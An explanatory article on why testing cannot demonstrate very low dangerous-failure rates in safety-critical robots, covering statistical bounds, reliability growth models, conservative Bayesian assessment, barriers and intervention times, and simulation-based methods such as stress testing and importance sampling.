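# Rare failures in safety-critical robots: the limits of testing, and evidence from safety barriers and intervention times

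## What has to be shown before a dangerous robot is used near people

A safety-critical robot is a computer-controlled machine that can injure or kill someone when it goes wrong. For example, an industrial arm can swing a car door through the space where a worker is standing. Mobile robots carry goods around warehouses and hospitals, and humanoids walk on two legs and may fall on someone nearby. Driverless cars share the road with pedestrians, and surgical robots hold instruments inside a patient's body.

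People who build or run such machines usually have to give an authority evidence that the machines are safe. Without it, they are denied access to the market or ordered to stop operating, according to *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a set of lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. A new Machinery Regulation takes effect in the European Union on 20 January 2027, and *Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) lists autonomous machines, collaboration between people and machines, and the safe use of artificial intelligence among the areas with new rules.

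The evidence has to show that the risk is acceptable, not that it is zero. The international vocabulary for electrical engineering defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. Lundteigen takes the word "unacceptable" to imply that risk cannot be zero, so somebody has to decide how much to accept. For a machine that can kill, the acceptable amount is very small. A rare failure is a dangerous failure so infrequent that a test programme of any feasible length would probably contain none. It is therefore hard to find good grounds for believing that such failures are rare enough.

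The robot and figures in this example are invented. A mobile robot carries loaded shelves through a warehouse where people walk around picking goods. The owner's target is at most one serious injury in ten million hours of operation. A scanner with its own electronics stops the wheels when someone comes too close, and a supervisor can stop the robot from a desk.

### What counts as a dangerous failure

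Software testers distinguish a fault from a failure. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of 247 papers on robot testing, defines a fault as something wrong inside the system, such as erroneous or missing code, and a failure as the system's inability to do its job. A fault can sit in a program for years without causing a failure. A robot can also fail when every part works as intended, because failures often come from interactions between components or from surroundings that nobody foresaw.

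A failure is dangerous when it exposes a person to harm. The opposite is a safe failure, a term from IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology* reproduces the definition, under which a safe failure triggers the protection when it isn't needed. If the warehouse robot stops for a shadow, the failure is safe and the robot loses a few seconds. The failure is dangerous if the robot keeps driving towards a picker because its software has mistaken her for a shadow, even if she jumps clear. The warehouse target is expressed in injuries, so treating every dangerous failure as an injury is a cautious assumption.

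### Rates per hour and probabilities per demand

A failure rate is the expected number of dangerous failures per hour, or per mile, of operation. It suits anything that works all the time, such as steering. A device that acts only when something goes wrong, such as an airbag, needs a different measure, its probability of failure on demand. A demand is an occasion on which the device has to act, and the probability is the chance that it fails to do its job on that occasion. An hourly rate would be misleading here, because a defective airbag in a car that never crashes would record no failures.

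In IEC 61508 the dividing line is one demand a year. A protective function with fewer demands than that gets a limit per demand; one with more frequent demands, or one that runs continuously, gets a limit per hour. The standard has four safety integrity levels, with these limits in Lundteigen's account:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Hours per dangerous failure |
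|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 100 million to 1 billion |

Lundteigen points out that the calculated figures leave out some kinds of failure and rest on uncertain data. Engineers cannot always include design or software mistakes in the calculation. A higher level therefore also brings stricter requirements for hardware, programming, procedures and tools.

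The per-demand and per-hour figures meet in one formula. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* reproduces it from the International Electrotechnical Commission, the body behind the standard:

hazard rate = demand rate × average probability of failure on demand

Suppose that normal driving puts someone in the warehouse in danger once in 10,000 hours, or a little less than once a year if the robot runs continuously. To meet the target, the scanner may fail on no more than one demand in a thousand, because 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour. Much of the appeal of separate protection is that multiplying two figures that can be measured gives a rate too low to measure directly.

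The thousandfold reduction holds only if the protection is adequately independent of the equipment that creates the demand, as the text in Omron explicitly states. A common cause is a single condition that creates a demand and disables the barrier, or disables two barriers at once. If dust blinds both the navigation camera and the scanner, for example, the scanner fails just when it is needed, and most of the reduction is lost.

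### Why the targets are so low

Targets for life-critical functions mostly lie between one dangerous failure in ten million hours and one in a billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, gives the historical requirement as a failure probability of about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours. It reserves the term "ultrareliability" for failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is also where level 3 of IEC 61508 begins.

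The target rates are low because fleets of robots run for so many hours in total. At one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, a single robot could run day and night for more than eleven years between failures, on average. But 10,000 such robots, each working 5,000 hours a year, would run 50 million hours and have 500 dangerous failures a year. A fleet of that size that just met the warehouse target would still seriously injure five people a year. At one serious injury in a billion hours, it would injure one person in twenty years. Authorities, companies or the public have to decide which of these rates to accept.

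Feasibility also limits how low a failure rate anyone can require. Lundteigen reports that some industries exclude level 4 because they think it unrealistic to build and operate a function that reliable, although many railway signalling functions comply with it.

### Why tests can refute "never" but cannot prove it

Chur and colleagues illustrate their review with a robot waiter, and one of its requirements is "The robot shall not crash into people." Taken literally, this requirement covers every moment of the robot's working life, so a single crash violates it. Crash-free shifts can't prove that the robot meets it, however many there are, because the next shift may bring a new situation.

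The best-known statement of this limit comes from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". His example was checking that a computer at his university multiplied pairs of 27-bit integers correctly. There are 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, they would take more than 10,000 years. A tester can therefore try only a tiny sample, which may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra also made the remark at a software engineering conference in 1969, and in a lecture text, *On the reliability of programs*, he wrote that testing shows the presence of bugs "very effectively".

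Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but not their absence concerns a mechanism that the tester treats as a black box, feeding in inputs and checking outputs. People often quote it as a broader dismissal of testing. Dijkstra's solution was to look inside, and to write programs with a structure that lets a person reason from a few cases to all the rest. The online essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that the remark also does not hold where someone can try every input. Nobody can do that for a robot, because its surroundings vary continuously and any test programme is a finite selection from them.

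Three similar-sounding claims about the warehouse robot need quite different evidence. The first is that it cannot hurt anybody. Only reasoning about how the robot works and where it runs could establish this, and that reasoning is no more reliable than its assumptions.

The owner's target is that the robot seriously injures someone less than once in ten million hours on average. Because this is a rate, the robot could meet the target and still injure someone tomorrow. Tests can support this claim but not prove it, and tests alone would need about thirty million hours without a serious injury to reach the customary 95 per cent confidence.

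The third claim is only that nobody was harmed in past trials lasting, say, 5,000 hours. Salesmen and journalists easily go from making this claim to making one of the others, but a robot a hundred times more dangerous than the target allows would have about a 95 per cent chance of the same clean record. An injury during those trials, however, would be strong evidence that the robot misses the target, because a robot that met it would have at most a 1 in 2,000 chance of injuring anyone in that time.

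A failure rate may seem an odd thing to ascribe to software, which does not wear out. Butler and Finelli accept that a program is simply correct or incorrect. But the world supplies its inputs in an unpredictable order, so the errors appear at random times. If a program handles K inputs an hour and each has the same small probability p of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is

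P(t) = 1 − e^(−Kpt)

At ten inputs a second, the warehouse target leaves room for fewer than three dangerous errors in a trillion inputs.

The value of p depends on the robot's operational profile, which is the set of situations it meets in use and how often each occurs. A failure rate therefore applies only to a robot in a given operational profile. For example, thousands of quiet night shifts in empty aisles are poor evidence of how often a robot will fail in the busy weeks before Christmas.

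### Barriers, people and time

Since tests of the whole robot cannot show by themselves that its failure rate is low enough, engineers add protection and collect evidence about how well it works. A safety barrier is a device, function or procedure, separate from the robot's normal control, that prevents or limits harm. Lundteigen gives examples from ordinary machinery, such as light curtains that detect a person nearby, interlock switches, controls that need both of the operator's hands, and emergency stop buttons. Process engineers use a wider term, "layer of protection", which in Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* also covers the ordinary control system. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Introduction*, treat the independence of each layer from the others as an important premise, but someone still has to check that it holds.

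A control barrier function is a mathematical function of the robot's state, such as its position and speed. The controller keeps the function's value non-negative so that the robot stays within a safe set of states. A control barrier function is different from a safety barrier, such as the warehouse scanner, and either can be used without the other.

Many barriers work by bringing the robot to a safe state, a condition it can enter and hold in which the hazard is under control. For the warehouse robot, this means standing still. For other machines, stopping can create a new hazard, as when a driverless car halts in the fast lane. Rausand notes that in some situations a safe state exists only as long as control continues. A walking humanoid, for example, falls over when it loses power.

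An emergency stop button works only if somebody presses it, so it depends on the intervention path, the chain by which a person notices a problem, decides what to do, and changes what the robot does. In the warehouse, a camera sends images over the network to the supervisor's screen, she notices the problem, decides to act and operates the control, and her command travels back over the network to the brakes. Any of these steps can fail. For the wireless part, European rules already require the machine to stop by itself when the correct control signal does not arrive. Lundteigen lists this among the general requirements.

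A stop that comes too late is also a dangerous failure. Response time runs from the start of a dangerous situation until the robot is in a safe state. It must be shorter than the time available, which runs from the same start until the harm can no longer be prevented. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Concepts and Requirements*, put response time first among the points to consider when specifying a safety function, and tie it to the time left before safety is lost.

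Suppose a picker steps out from behind a rack, and the robot must stop within 1.5 seconds to avoid hitting her. The scanner and its electronics take 0.3 seconds and the brakes take 0.9, so the robot stops in time. A supervisor who takes two seconds to look up is too late, even if the stop button, the network and the brakes all work perfectly. Some manufacturers may count response time from the moment of detection, which leaves out any time the picker was in danger before the scanner detected her. The 0.3 and 0.9 seconds are timing assumptions, which are stated upper limits on delays that a safety claim depends on. A worn brake or a busy processor can make a delay exceed its limit. Engineers often convert the requirement to stop in time into a minimum distance between person and machine.

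A safety case has to bring all this together in a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the warehouse robot, it would have to connect the rate of demands, the scanner's reliability, the braking times and whatever credit the supervisor deserves to the figure of one serious injury in ten million hours. The stated use matters as much as the figure. If the owner moves the robot to a shop where children run about, the demands and the time available change, and the old argument no longer applies.

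## What a run of tests without a failure proves

The best result a test programme can have is a long run without a dangerous failure. Simple arithmetic then gives an upper limit on how often the robot fails.

### The zero-failure bound

A tester puts a robot through n trials. In each one a dummy slides into the robot's path and the robot has to stop. Assume that the robot has the same unknown probability p of failing in every trial, and that no trial affects another. The chance that it passes all of them is then

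(1 − p)ⁿ

A robot with a high p would probably have failed somewhere along the way, so a clean record is evidence against high values of p. Statisticians customarily rule out every value that would have produced a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value that survives satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives the 95 per cent upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

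| Trials without a failure | 95 per cent upper limit | 3/n | Roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.139 | 0.15 | 1 in 7 |
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.06 | 1 in 17 |
| 3,000 | 0.000998 | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 9.99 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁹ | 1 in a billion |

Twenty good stops in front of a customer are therefore compatible with a robot that fails to stop one time in seven.

For a robot that works continuously, testing is measured in hours instead of trials. If the robot has λ dangerous failures per hour, the chance of t hours without one is e^(−λt). Setting this chance to 0.05 gives an upper limit on λ of about 3/t. The warehouse robot's target is one serious injury in ten million hours, so it needs 30 million hours without one. Running day and night, a single robot would take about 3,400 years to reach that total. A hundred robots would collect 876,000 hours a year and take about 34 years.

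*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from an annex to IEC 61508 that uses the same arithmetic. For software with a history of use, the table lists 30 million failure-free hours for level 2 and 3 billion for level 4, at 95 per cent confidence. At 99 per cent confidence, the factor of 3 becomes 4.6.

The 95 per cent means that a robot which missed the target would have injured someone in at least 95 out of 100 such test programmes. It is not the probability that this robot meets the target. That probability also depends on how likely the robot was to meet the target before the tests, which the bound does not take into account.

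Robots that are safe enough can also fail this test. A robot that exactly meets the target has only a 5 per cent chance of running for 30 million hours without injuring anyone. Even a robot ten times safer than the target has about one chance in four of injuring someone in that time, and a single injury would raise the necessary running time to about 47 million hours.

### A billion to one

Butler and Finelli did their calculation in 1993 for a much stricter target, a probability of failure of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it fails once in ten billion hours on average, a thousand times less often than the warehouse target allows. They calculated how long a tester would have to wait, on average, to see such a system fail once:

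| Copies on test | Hours until the first failure | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁰ | 1,141,550 |
| 10 | 10⁹ | 114,155 |
| 100 | 10⁸ | 11,415 |
| 10,000 | 10⁶ | 114 |

These are expected waiting times. A run without failures would have to last three times as long to give 95 per cent confidence. Butler and Finelli add that such systems usually cost too much to test more than ten copies at once, so the realistic wait is over a hundred thousand years.

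Observing one failure would also prove little. Suppose the tester wants to distinguish a system that meets the target from one that fails ten times as often, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of rejecting a good one. If the test ends at the first failure, the bad system passes more than half the time. Waiting for three failures cuts that to about 1 per cent, but the test would then take 342 years even with 10,000 copies running at once. The only exceptions in their paper are systems that act so seldom that a tester can run through years of inputs in days.

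### Why fixing bugs does not shorten the wait

Developers find and repair the cause of each failure, then continue testing, and the gaps between failures grow. An engineer can fit a formula, called a reliability growth model, to those gaps to estimate how reliable the program is after the latest repair. This seems to avoid the difficulty of measuring rare failures, because the model uses failures from early in testing to predict a time when there will be hardly any.

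Butler and Finelli tried it on six programs from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In the program labelled A1, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 in the first recorded version to 0.00077 in the sixth. On a logarithmic scale, the points lie roughly on a straight line, with each repair cutting the failure probability to about a quarter of its previous value. At ten inputs a second, the target requires a failure probability of no more than 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, which the line reaches after developers remove 23 bugs.

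The last bug is the hardest to find. According to the model, bug 23 causes a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs. At a tenth of a second per input, the tester would wait about 340,000 years for that bug alone to appear. For the other five programs, the estimates range from 45,000 to 680,000 years. All six estimates depend on the line staying straight far beyond the data, which for A1 means over a further eleven powers of ten.

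*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the same slowdown in failure data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the estimate at that point. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

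They argue that this happens because some faults cause failures much more often than others. Developers find and remove those faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. Most growth models ignore this possibility, which is unacceptable for a dangerous machine. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to gain confidence in a repair is to see the repaired program complete a long run without a failure.

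### How long a clean record is likely to last

A warehouse owner may care less about an upper limit than about the chance that a robot with t₀ failure-free hours will run for another t hours without failing. Littlewood and Strigini calculate this chance using Bayesian statistics, in which a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something. The assessor starts with a prior, which gives a weight to each possible failure rate, and then uses the test results to update the weights. The updated set of weights is the posterior.

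They first take an assessor who knows nothing and gives every failure rate the same weight. After t₀ clean hours, the weight of each rate λ shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt₀), the chance that a robot with that rate would have come through clean. High rates lose most of their weight and low ones keep it. Averaging the chance of t further clean hours over the new weights gives

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

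When t equals t₀, the result is one half. A system that has run for some time without failure therefore has an even chance of running that long again without failure. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, an assessor must first observe a billion such hours. After 5,000 hours without failure, the warehouse robot has an even chance of another 5,000, a one in ten chance of another 45,000, and about a one in 2,000 chance of another ten million.

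Littlewood and Strigini admit that complete ignorance is an unrealistic starting point, so they also considered an assessor with some faith in the developers. In their example, the system must have an even chance of surviving a million hours, but the test lasts only a thousand. They looked for prior beliefs that would lead the assessor to accept the system after a test without failures. Before the test, an assessor with one of these priors already gave the system a 46 per cent chance of surviving a million hours, and the test raised that to only 50 per cent.

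### What breaks the arithmetic

All these results rest on assumptions about the tests, and the robot's circumstances can break every one of them.

The n in the formula counts independent trials. A thousand passes of the same rack under the same lights are not a thousand independent trials, because whatever made the first pass succeed probably made the others succeed too. If runs come in batches of ten that succeed or fail together, 3,000 clean runs count as only 300 trials, and the upper limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, accept that software failures tend to depend on each other in the short term, but think that whole missions, or periods far apart, can usually count as independent. For the warehouse, this would mean treating each shift, rather than each second, as a trial.

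Test runs can also depend on each other in a subtler way, because a program may keep data from one run to the next. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs. The counter can go no higher than 65,535, after which it returns to zero and the program gives a wrong answer. A tester could see 65,535 correct runs before the next one fails. For similar reasons, they reject the idea that a million copies running for an hour each are equivalent to one copy running for a million hours. If the staff restart all hundred warehouse robots every evening, 34 years of running without a failure provide no evidence about how a robot will behave when someone forgets to restart it.

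The tests must also match the operational profile. Suppose the aisles are so crowded in one hour out of a hundred that pickers step out from behind each other, and the test programme includes no such hours. The robot could injure someone once in every thousand crowded hours and still pass every test. Its overall rate would be one injury in 100,000 hours, a hundred times the target. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) makes the related point that whether testing finds a failure does not show how often a program fails in use.

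Daniels and Tudor illustrate a mismatch with a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it had started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure, then failed on 29 February 2020. They also cite the Ariane 5 rocket, where a small change in operational profile from its predecessor, Ariane 4, had catastrophic effects on the software's behaviour.

A third assumption is that the robot stays the same. Daniels and Tudor argue that the evidence covers only the version tested, on the same hardware, and that the count of hours restarts after any change unless someone can justify keeping the earlier data. If the supplier updates the hundred warehouse robots every month, each version collects about 73,000 hours. A month without an injury then supports an upper limit of roughly one injury in 24,000 hours, some 400 times the target rate. The safety case is the place to decide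 whether an owner may carry evidence over from one version to the next.

Finally, a test counts only the failures that someone recognises. Butler and Finelli observe that checking whether a program's answer is right often takes much longer than producing it. Serious injuries are hard to overlook, but tests with dummies or alert staff produce none, so the tester has to count dangerous failures instead. Some of these may not be logged, such as when a robot brushes past a picker who happens to lean the other way. If staff notice one dangerous failure in ten, a run with no recorded failures gives an upper limit of 3/t for the rate of noticeable failures, but 30/t for the rate of all dangerous failures.

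Daniels and Tudor conclude from their examples that many statistical models of software reliability deserve no confidence. The civil aviation standard for software, DO-178C, likewise offers no method for giving software a failure rate, whereas IEC 61508 accepts statistical evidence. The examples do not quite justify rejecting the statistics altogether, because the fault lay in the choice of trials. A test programme that sampled dates across the calendar, and robots at every stage between restarts, would have had a fair chance of catching both the leap day and the counter. But Daniels and Tudor also point out that it is hard to identify everything in a program's surroundings that it depends on, and a tester cannot sample a condition that nobody has thought of. So 30 million hours is better understood as the minimum the warehouse owner would need than as a sufficient amount.

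### Stating only what one can defend

Because tests alone fall far short of the evidence needed, any earlier knowledge of the robot is valuable. The usual Bayesian way of including it requires a complete prior, which gives a weight to every possible failure rate, but nobody knows enough to specify one. An assessor who picks a convenient curve for the prior therefore adds assumptions that no evidence supports. Data with many failures would soon correct these assumptions, but when the tests produce no failures, the assumptions can determine the result.

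In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few defensible beliefs, considers every prior consistent with them, and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues apply the method to driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). Their assessor must decide whether the failure rate is below a required rate, p. Before any road tests, the assessor believes with confidence θ that the developers have reached a stricter engineering goal, ε. The assessor also sets a lower limit on the failure rate, since tyres can burst however good the software is, but does not specify how probability is distributed between these points.

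The worst prior that fits these beliefs has only two points. All of θ sits exactly at ε, so that a good car is only just as good as the developers hoped. The remaining 1 − θ sits just above p, where a car misses the requirement but by so little that the tests are least likely to expose it. After n clean miles or hours, the assessor's confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

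In terms of odds, n clean hours multiply the assessor's starting odds by about e^(n(p − ε)). Confidence of 95 per cent corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, so the necessary running time is

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

For the warehouse robot, p is one serious injury in ten million hours. If the developers' goal was a hundred times stricter, one in a billion, the formula gives these running times:

| Confidence beforehand that the robot meets the stricter goal | Clean hours needed | Years for 100 robots |
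|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 52 million | 59 |
| 50 per cent | 30 million | 34 |
| 90 per cent | 7.5 million | 8.6 |
| 95 per cent | none | none |

Zhao and colleagues' own figures follow the same pattern. Their requirement is the 2013 American death rate with human drivers, 1.09 per hundred million miles, and their goal is again a hundred times stricter. An assessor with 90 per cent prior confidence needs 69 million miles without a death, and one with 10 per cent needs 476 million. The ordinary zero-failure bound, which uses no prior, gives 275 million, a figure popularised by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation. With good evidence beforehand, even a cautious use of the prior can therefore cut the mileage to a quarter of that bound, though weak evidence raises it above the bound.

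With this method, the assessor can never claim a rate better than ε, however many miles the cars drive without a failure, because the stated beliefs allow every good car to have a rate of exactly ε. After one death, an assessor with 90 per cent prior confidence needs 3.88 billion miles to support a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a prior that gives all rates equal weight.

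Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the mathematics to software that acts only on demand. They calculate the worst-case probability that it will handle the next m demands correctly. One of their comparisons shows how much a seemingly neutral prior can add to an assessor's confidence. If the assessor gives every probability of failure on demand equal weight, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough for 99 per cent confidence that the software will handle the next 46 correctly.

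They then kept only the weight that prior places on each of three bands of failure rate: below one failure in a million demands, between that and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. Under the worst prior with the same three weights, the assessor needs 46,861 demands. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the shape of the curve within the bands, for which the assessor may have had no evidence.

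The effect of a failure depends on what the assessor stated beforehand. With one failure, the total required rises to 9,229 demands under the equal-weight prior and to 52,320 under the conservative one. But if the assessor had drawn the upper dividing line at, say, one failure in 1,000 demands instead of one in 10,000, no number of later successes could restore the claim. The same is true if the assessor stated only that the software may be free of faults. One failure shows that it isn't, and because the assessor said nothing about how often faulty software might fail, the worst case is that it fails almost every time.

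An assessor must work out the worst prior separately for each question. When Zhao and colleagues took the prior that is worst for the average failure rate and used it to calculate confidence in an upper limit, the results were too optimistic. These calculations also assume that trials are independent, and Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Salako and Zhao in which small departures from independence had a significant effect.

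### The objection that the prior carries the conclusion

In the warehouse table, an assessor who starts with 95 per cent confidence needs no tests, while one who starts at 90 per cent must run a hundred robots for more than eight years to gain the other five percentage points. A sceptic could fairly object that the assessor assumed the conclusion at the start. Salako and Muhammad concede that, for very low failure rates, the beliefs that make the method feasible will strongly influence the result, and Littlewood and Strigini found the same with their thousand-hour test.

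The objection is correct, but it applies equally to an owner who uses no Bayesian statistics. An owner who tests a robot for 5,000 hours and then uses it around people is relying on a belief that it was probably safe already, because the tests are far too short to show that it is. With conservative Bayesian inference, the owner states this belief explicitly, for example as "we are 90 per cent confident that this robot will seriously injure no more than one person in a billion hours", and a regulator can then ask what the 90 per cent is based on.

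Littlewood and Strigini show that a good record with earlier products is weak evidence that a new one will be safe enough. If a development method has succeeded in all of n previous projects, and the assessor had no opinion of it before that, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so eight successes out of eight give 90 per cent. Counting a project as a success also requires knowing that its product reached the very low failure rate, which takes the same enormous amount of operating experience. The new product must also resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure that resemblance for software.

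Bertolino and Strigini suggest considering instead the probability that the software contains no dangerous fault at all. The advantage is that this probability does not fall as the fleet grows. In one of their examples, a manufacturer sells a million cars, each making 300 trips a year for ten years. Even if a critical system fails on only one trip in a billion, the chance that it never fails in any of the cars is 5 per cent. But if the system has a 90 per cent probability of containing no dangerous fault, the chance of no failure is at least 90 per cent over any number of trips.

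They think such confidence is plausible only in special cases, such as a very carefully checked program of a few lines that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, or a proof that excludes one particular kind of dangerous behaviour. In the warehouse, the logic that stops the wheels when the scanner detects something close might qualify, though the scanner itself can still break or get dirty. Software that has learnt from examples to recognise people in camera images would not qualify. Zhao and colleagues also expect strong prior beliefs to come mainly from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify without relying on machine learning.

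Even a short test is useful, because a belief that software is perfect gives no indication of how bad the software is if the belief is wrong. Bertolino and Strigini recall that the Space Shuttle's software was first delivered with a fault that had more than a 1 in 100 chance of causing an error at start-up. Ariane 5's guidance system had a fault that was certain to destroy the mission. A single realistic test can detect a fault like Ariane 5's.

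Littlewood and Strigini advise designing systems so that no piece of software has to be that reliable. They cite guidance for the British nuclear industry, under which an assessor could never assume that safety-critical software would fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000, however good it appeared. Supporting that figure at 95 per cent confidence takes 30,000 demands without a failure, provided that the demands are independent and resemble those the software will meet in use. A test rig that produced one demand a minute could run them in three weeks.

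## Simulation and tests that search for rare failures

A simulator can run many copies of the warehouse robot at once, faster than real time. With a thousand copies at ten times normal speed, 30 million hours of testing would take about four months. Butler and Finelli's stricter target would still take more than three centuries. Simulation is popular with researchers. In the review by Chur and colleagues, 43 papers deal mainly with testing in simulators and 13 with real-world testing.

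Engineers can also choose the simulated situations so that they learn more from each run. Finding failures and estimating how often they occur require different methods. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compares these two aims with two older kinds of software testing. Debug testing looks for faults and usually ignores the operational profile, whereas acceptance testing draws its cases from that profile.

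Driverless car companies mostly test selected dangerous scenarios, which is closer to debugging than to measuring how often the car fails. They may track how many kinds of scenario they have covered, but even complete coverage does not give a failure rate. To get one, a tester has to multiply the failure probability in each kind of scenario by how often that kind occurs, then add up the results. A search that finds more faults does not always make a car safer either, because the extra faults might hardly ever cause a failure in use.

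### Searching for a failure

Falsification is the search for a situation in which a system breaks a stated safety rule. In adaptive stress testing, a learning program runs this search by controlling the system's surroundings. The program receives a reward when the system comes close to failing, and so learns which disturbances push the system toward failure. Researchers first applied adaptive stress testing to aircraft collision avoidance and driverless cars.

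Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2020), in *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems*, adapted the method to an industrial robot cell. Fences, a laser scanner and a light curtain were meant to prevent a worker from touching the moving robot. The researchers introduced three flaws, one at a time: a scanner zone that was too narrow, a robot path that extended into a maintenance bay, and a missing piece of fence.

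A virtual worker then tried to get hit. It could combine five walking movements with six movements of the upper body, which gave 30 possible actions. Each attempt consisted of eight actions, so there were about 656 billion possible sequences. After each action, the program calculated a safety index from the distance d between worker and robot and the speed v of the robot's fastest joint:

safety index = (d² + 1) × e^(−v)

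The reward was one divided by this index, so it rose as the worker got closer to a fast-moving robot. The program used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of action sequences and spends more attempts on the branches with higher rewards. The researchers ran two versions of this search and a random search ten times each per flaw, with up to 200 attempts per run.

| Search method | Narrow scanner zone | Altered robot path | Missing fence |
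|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3 of 10 runs | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Tree search, first version | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Tree search, second version | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The guided searches found the flaw in 57 of 60 runs, and the random search found it in 14 of 30. This is good evidence that guidance helps, at least with flaws of this sort and with starting points that the researchers chose near them. But three guided runs missed a flaw that was there, and Huck and colleagues say the method cannot guarantee safety.

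The results also do not measure how often a real worker would get hurt. The original version of adaptive stress testing rewards likely actions so that it finds plausible failures, but Huck and colleagues removed that reward because they wanted to find hazards however improbable. Their virtual worker was also simple, with no moving arms, and the program only checked whether the robot was within reach.

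*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) maps the conditions under which a robot arm starts to fail. Kim works for AgentAI, a company in Seoul, and ROBOGATE is its testing tool. Two simulated arms each made 10,000 attempts to pick up and place an object, with friction, mass and other conditions varied widely. One of the arms, a Franka Panda, then made another 10,000 attempts in the ranges where it had succeeded between 30 and 70 per cent of the time. The 30,000 attempts took less than 14 hours on one graphics card.

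From the Franka's attempts, Kim derived a formula for the friction at which half of them succeed, given an object of m kilograms:

friction = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

A 100-gram object needs a friction coefficient of about 0.43. For a one-kilogram object, the formula gives 0.82, although the paper's text has 0.62.

The map helps an engineer choose a gripper, but it describes common failures rather than rare ones. Even at the highest friction tested, 1.2, the fitted curve predicts that about 6 per cent of attempts with the 100-gram object will fail. Kim recommends using the Franka only where friction exceeds 0.49, roughly the level at which half the attempts fail. The arm's overall success rate of 33.3 per cent in the first stage doesn't predict how often it would succeed in any factory, because the conditions came from chosen ranges rather than an operational profile.

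### Making failures common and correcting for it

To estimate a failure probability p by plain simulation, a tester draws n situations from the operational profile and counts the failures. The typical error, as a fraction of p, is

relative error = √[(1 − p) / (np)]

If the probability of failure per run, p, is one in a million, estimating it with a relative error of 10 per cent requires about 100 million runs, because the tester needs about a hundred failures and one occurs every million runs on average.

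Importance sampling makes failures more frequent by drawing test situations from a distribution in which dangerous ones are common. To correct for this, the tester weights each run by the probability of its situation in real use divided by its probability in the test. The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of the failed runs divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose a picker steps out very close to the warehouse robot in one encounter in 1,000, and the floor is wet in one in 100. If these events are independent, they coincide in one encounter in 100,000. If the robot fails to stop in a tenth of those cases and never fails otherwise, p is one in a million.

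The tester simulates only close encounters on a wet floor and gives every run a weight of 1/100,000. In 900 runs, about 90 fail, so the estimate is 90/900 × 1/100,000, or one in a million. The number of failures would typically vary by about 9, a relative error of 10 per cent. At one run a second, the tester needs 15 minutes instead of more than three years.

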